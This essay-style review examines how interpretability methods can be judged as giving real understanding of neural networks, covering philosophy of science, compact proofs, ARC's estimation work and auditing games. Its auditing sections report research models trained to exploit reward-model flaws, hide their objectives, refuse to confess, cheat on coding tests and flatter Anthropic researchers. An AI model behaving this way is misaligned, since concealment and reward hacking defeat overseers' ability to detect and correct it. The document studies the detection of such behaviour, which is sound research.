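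The score should also stay the same when researchers make changes that cannot affect what the model does, such as merging normalisation layers or adding blocks that do nothing. If either change shifts the score by as much as it differs between two architectures, the score is not a sound basis for choosing between those architectures.

The improvement then has to appear in a test that the training or search did not use. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists is a good example because it concerned how the complete model behaved on unusual inputs. But a similar attack also worked on dense models, so the result supports their account of the circuit more than it shows an advantage of sparse training. To measure that advantage, researchers could plant the same shortcuts in several sparse and several dense models of equal accuracy, mix in clean models of both kinds, and ask auditors to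 find the shortcuts without telling them which models have any. If the auditors found more of the shortcuts in the sparse models in the same time, without more false alarms on the clean ones, the constraint would have made the models easier to understand, regardless of circuit size.

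## What would count as understanding a model, and which tests come closest?

An auditor who finds a planted shortcut has learned something true about a model but may still have no idea how the model works. Whether that counts as understanding depends on the definition of understanding, which philosophers of science disagree about.

### Three accounts of understanding

On one account, understanding something means grasping what depends on what. Woodward (2003), in *Making Things Happen*, argues that a good explanation lets people answer "what if" questions about how the outcome would have changed under different conditions. Hills (2016), in *Understanding Why*, says understanding involves abilities that someone who has only memorised a correct explanation lacks, such as putting it into their own words and applying it to a similar case. For a learned model, the "what if" questions can be about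 the input (what if the applicant earned more?) or the network (what if this component stopped working?).

De Regt (2017), in *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, puts more weight on the people who use a theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt also requires the explanation to be consistent and fit the evidence.

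A third view, which Elgin (2017) defends in *True Enough*, is that an account can be partly false and still give understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but in a thin gas the molecules' size and attraction make so little difference that leaving them out helps people see what matters.

Three cases show where these accounts differ. They all concern a small network that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). It does this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying the number it attends to.

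- **A printout of the weights** would contain about 8,300 numbers. With a computer, it would answer any "what if" question, including questions about a damaged network. But nobody could see a single consequence by reading it, so it isn't intelligible.
- **A lookup table** would need a row for each of the 16.8 million possible inputs, which makes it far larger than the network. It answers questions about inputs at once, but none about what would happen if part of the network changed.
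- **A false story** might be that the network sorts the four numbers and reports the last one. This is easy to grasp and predicts the network's answer more than 99% of the time.

The false story is the hardest case because it comes close to meeting de Regt's conditions if the only evidence is the network's outputs. It fails on questions about the network's internals, since there is no sorting step to interfere with. It also gives no reason to expect one kind of mistake over another, whereas Gross and colleagues found that the copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, so errors are more likely when all four numbers are that small. Elgin's view doesn't make the story acceptable, because the story is false about what it is supposed to explain. The claim that "the network attends only to the largest number" is also false, but that inaccuracy is usually harmless.

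### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of whether they understand something. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain the mechanism exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films. They suggest it arises partly because people can see a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

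In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in users of AI explanations. They showed SHAP explanations of individual predictions to people without technical training, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online. The participants had to work out from these how the model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell after the researchers tested them.

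Generalising from a few explanations is risky even if each one is correct. *ExSum* gives an example from a classifier of film reviews. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48 and the word "for" an attribution close to zero. A reader might conclude that the model relies heavily on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for". *ExSum* turns such a conclusion into an explicit rule, for example that every word more positive than "memorable" has an attribution of at least 0.48, and scores the rule in three ways:

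- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies, here 1.6%.
- Validity is the share of those words for which the rule is true, here 3.1%.
- Sharpness measures how specific the rule is. It is 1 minus the chance that a randomly chosen word would satisfy it, here 99.8%.

For the rule to hold for 90% of the words, the range has to widen to between −0.01 and 1. This reduces sharpness to 28.6%, and the rule then means little more than that the attribution probably isn't negative. The other half of the reader's conclusion is also often wrong, since more than a third of words like "for" had non-negligible attributions.

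Coverage, validity and sharpness measure the quality of a reader's beliefs about the explanations, not whether the explanations are accurate. If SHAP misrepresents the model, a rule could score well on all three and still describe the model wrongly.

### Judging explanations by their virtues

Two careful explanations can also contradict each other. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible but apparently valid mechanisms for the same model. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

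An explanation must first meet four conditions. It has to be about the network itself and not, say, the surrounding software. It must refer to things that exist in the network, give a step-by-step causal account, and make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Explanations that meet these conditions then compete on their virtues:

| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the data already observed probable |
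| Precision | It commits to some outcomes and rules out others |
| Prior probability | It is likely, given what researchers already know |
| Co-explanation and unification | It connects several observations and doesn't just explain each one separately |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | It involves few entities, or has a short description |
| Fruitfulness | It makes later observations probable too |
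| Being hard to vary | No small change would improve it |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks |

Most of these have a formula. For co-explanation, it is:

co-explanation = log P(all the data, given E) − sum of log P(each observation, given E)

where E is the explanation. Suppose a model sometimes fails at two tasks, each half the time. If E is that both tasks use the same component, then the failures should coincide, and a double failure has a probability of 1/2. Treating the failures as unrelated would give 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, co-explanation is log(1/2) − log(1/4) = 1 bit.

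An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would increase its log accuracy minus its complexity. Suppose someone adds an exception to the sorting explanation for every input on which it fails. If each exception takes 15 bits to describe and improves the fit by only 8 bits, the exceptions make the explanation worse.

By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find weaknesses in all the methods they review. Sparse autoencoders are too easy to adjust, because researchers can add features without a clear reason and some features barely affect the model's output. Circuit research usually treats each task separately, even when two tasks share components, and appeals to few general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved.

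The framework makes disagreements more precise but won't always settle them. Two incompatible explanations can each be at a local maximum, and the virtues can conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity for networks. Simplicity may also mislead, since training doesn't guarantee that a network uses the simplest available mechanism. The virtues are therefore most useful for deciding which explanation to test next.

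### A processor whose workings were already known

One way to check a method is to use it on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. Jonas and Kording then studied it with standard methods from neuroscience.

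In one experiment, they disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, because that game needed an operation that the other two didn't. Transistors carry out basic operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor".

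This is a warning for research on circuits. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong would get a perfect score of 1 across these three games on the specificity measure that Barez and colleagues recommend. Testing more programs would probably lower the score but still not reveal what the transistor does.

Other analyses found real patterns. Some transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the pixel on the screen, and a statistical summary of all the activity picked up the chip's clock signal. But none of the methods recovered the chip's organisation, in which registers store values, an arithmetic unit combines them and a decoder interprets instructions. Jonas and Kording could recognise this failure only because they already knew how the chip was organised.

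The comparison with neural networks has limits. Engineers designed the chip in separate modules, and a trained network may have no equally neat description. Researchers can also run more precise experiments on networks than Jonas and Kording tried on the chip. A method that passed the microprocessor test might still fail on a learned model. But if a method fails on the chip, which was built to be understandable, we need a good argument for expecting it to work on a network that wasn't built that way.

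### Finding a hidden objective

Auditing games test whether investigators can discover something they don't already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. The model learned about these supposed flaws from invented documents. According to one, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

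Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

The result shows that the available tools can uncover a hidden objective, but it is weaker evidence that the teams understood the network. A team that finds the invented documents can work out the objective without knowing how the network represents or pursues it. Four teams and one model are also too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

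In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents that investigated the same model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a much wider range of models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or making up citations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods. An AI investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

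With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with tools that made the model continue raw text (58.0%), write the user's next message (53.2%) or start its answer with chosen words (51.6%). All three tools used a wide variety of prompts supplied by another language model, and none used the network's internals. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company. When the investigator made the model write users' messages, the model produced messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

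Tools that examine or change the network's internal activity helped only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they reduced it by nearly 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, raising detections of a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16, but two of the tools that work from outside the network detected it in 15.

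Part of the problem was how the investigator used the tool's output. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as investigators become more capable. The same gap could affect human readers, because an accurate feature description helps them only if it leads them to the right hypothesis.

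The success rate in these games doesn't show how often an investigator would raise false alarms about a model without a planted behaviour, because every model had one and wrong guesses weren't penalised. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own. And an investigator can name a behaviour correctly without being able to say which part of the network produces it or when it will next appear.

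### Proving how well a model performs

Compact proofs test the explanation of a mechanism more directly. Someone who understands why a network works should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. Gross and colleagues measure a proof by its length, approximated by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it, and by the accuracy it guarantees. Better understanding should allow a shorter proof to guarantee higher accuracy.

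The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing such a proof on 151 copies of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The simplest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one splits the network into separate paths and uses a mathematical property of this design. It can establish that the network handles 50, 10, 20, 30 correctly by checking only simpler sequences that contain 50 and 30 with either 10 or 20, but not both. The shortest proofs also use what the researchers learned about the mechanism, such as how attention grows with the size of a number.

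| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into paths and check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but without using the fact that some parts hardly vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five points lower. The proofs in the last two rows are about equally long, but using one piece of understanding doubles the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same kind tended to give better guarantees for networks that the simplified account fitted more closely.

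This test handles the three earlier cases well. The printout leads only to the longest proof, because using it means running the network. A lookup table doesn't shorten the proof, since someone would have to check each row against the network. The sorting story can't support a short proof, because the proof has to start from the actual weights, which don't sort anything.

The main difficulty is that a proof has to allow for the largest possible error from whatever the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified three parts of the network separately, each simplification was nearly exact, but the small errors could in the worst case combine into one so large that the proof guaranteed nothing useful. The errors mostly didn't combine that way, but the researchers couldn't show why without doing the full calculation. In a deep network, such errors would accumulate from layer to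 layer.

Writing proofs by hand is another obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activity of many layers. The proof treats features as acting separately, so its error grows when several affect the same neuron. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the features' total effect on a neuron. Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The resulting bounds are informative for single layers of a particular type but still guarantee nothing for the whole model.

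Even a perfect compact proof would cover only the property it is about. A proof that a network is 95% accurate on random inputs doesn't show which 5% it might get wrong, or what it does on other inputs. A proof also doesn't have to teach anyone anything, since a computer can check it. Gross and colleagues say their proofs did not lead to new kinds of insight about the network.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

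Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating what typically happens, instead of proving what happens at worst, might get around the problem of errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, has made this its main project. The usual way to find out how often a model does something is to run it on a random sample of inputs. ARC wants to calculate that frequency from the weights at least as accurately, with the same amount of computing.

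ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, and each has a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can test the conditions separately with about three million samples and multiply the results to get a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who just ran the model would need around 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe.

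ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known outputs but keep 0 for the untested inputs, giving an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. It would need a structural reason why the network always outputs 1 to reach an estimate of 1. An ARC researcher acknowledges in an overview that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so it isn't always clear whether a method qualifies.

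The best results so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs, without running the network on any of them. It then calculates, layer by layer up to the output, each unit's average, how the units vary together, and more complicated statistics of the same kind.

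In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which a sample of that size would almost always miss.

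But a random network has learned nothing, so these estimates don't explain any learned behaviour. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees hold only for random weights. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

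Trained networks are much harder to understand, as shown by ARC's *AlgZoo*, whose networks perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network discussed has ten parameters and handles lists of two numbers. ARC showed that its answer depends on comparing two weighted inputs, and that it can make mistakes only because the two weights, which should be equal, differ by about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

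ARC also proposes a definition of full understanding, based on how surprising the model's performance remains given the explanation. Each yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit of surprise. Understanding is full if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The explanation of the ten-parameter network required 18 such checks and two comparisons of nearly equal weights, which together added about 22 bits, for a total of around 40. ARC thinks this plausibly meets the standard. Checking a much deeper network in the same piecemeal way would add far too many bits.

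ARC believes that it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but it has failed to understand one with 432. That network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One of them tracks the largest number up to the step before last. They used the same idea to build a larger network by hand, with 99% accuracy. But they couldn't use this knowledge to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, because the other neurons have denser connections and the small errors add up. In many studies of circuits, five well-described neurons and a working reconstruction would count as a success.

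ARC's test also has to rule out a form of lookup table, since an "explanation" could simply state the network's average output. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network from an explanation that is not much longer than the network itself, and so too short to store all the answers. But ARC doesn't require the explanation to be readable, and expects that it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm could therefore pass the test completely without anyone involved understanding the network in de Regt's sense.

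### Is practical success enough?

Researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach to interpretability, which judges methods by their results on measurable safety tasks, from an ambitious one, which aims for a complete account of the mechanism. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind argued for the first in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Leo Gao defended the second in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

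ARC's difficulties with a 432-parameter model are a strong argument for the pragmatic side. Widely used language models have billions of parameters, and people have to make decisions about them before they have a complete account. Engineers in other fields also work with partial theories, which Elgin would say can give real understanding. Another advantage of practical tests is that even a promising method can clearly fail them. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty reduced the investigator's success to 22.3%, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have.

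The ambitious side can point to the same benchmark. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models but 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Methods chosen for their practical success therefore stopped working when the models were better trained at concealment, and nobody knows which group future models will resemble. Rare behaviour is also a problem, because a model that causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses will probably pass every practical test. In its overview, ARC argues that nobody should assume a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour, especially if the model may have learned to look safe.

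However, no ambitious method has yet done better on the hard cases, and there may be a limit to what anyone can learn from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis can reveal more than its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble a network's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as interpretability, since the approach doesn't depend on human understanding.

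How much understanding an auditor needs depends partly on what they want to conclude. An auditor who finds a hidden objective and confirms it with new prompts has good grounds for holding the model back, even without knowing which neurons are involved. It is harder to conclude that a model has no hidden objective, because a search that finds nothing may have missed one. The auditor would need either evidence that the same search reliably finds hidden objectives in similar models, or an account of the network complete enough to rule one out.
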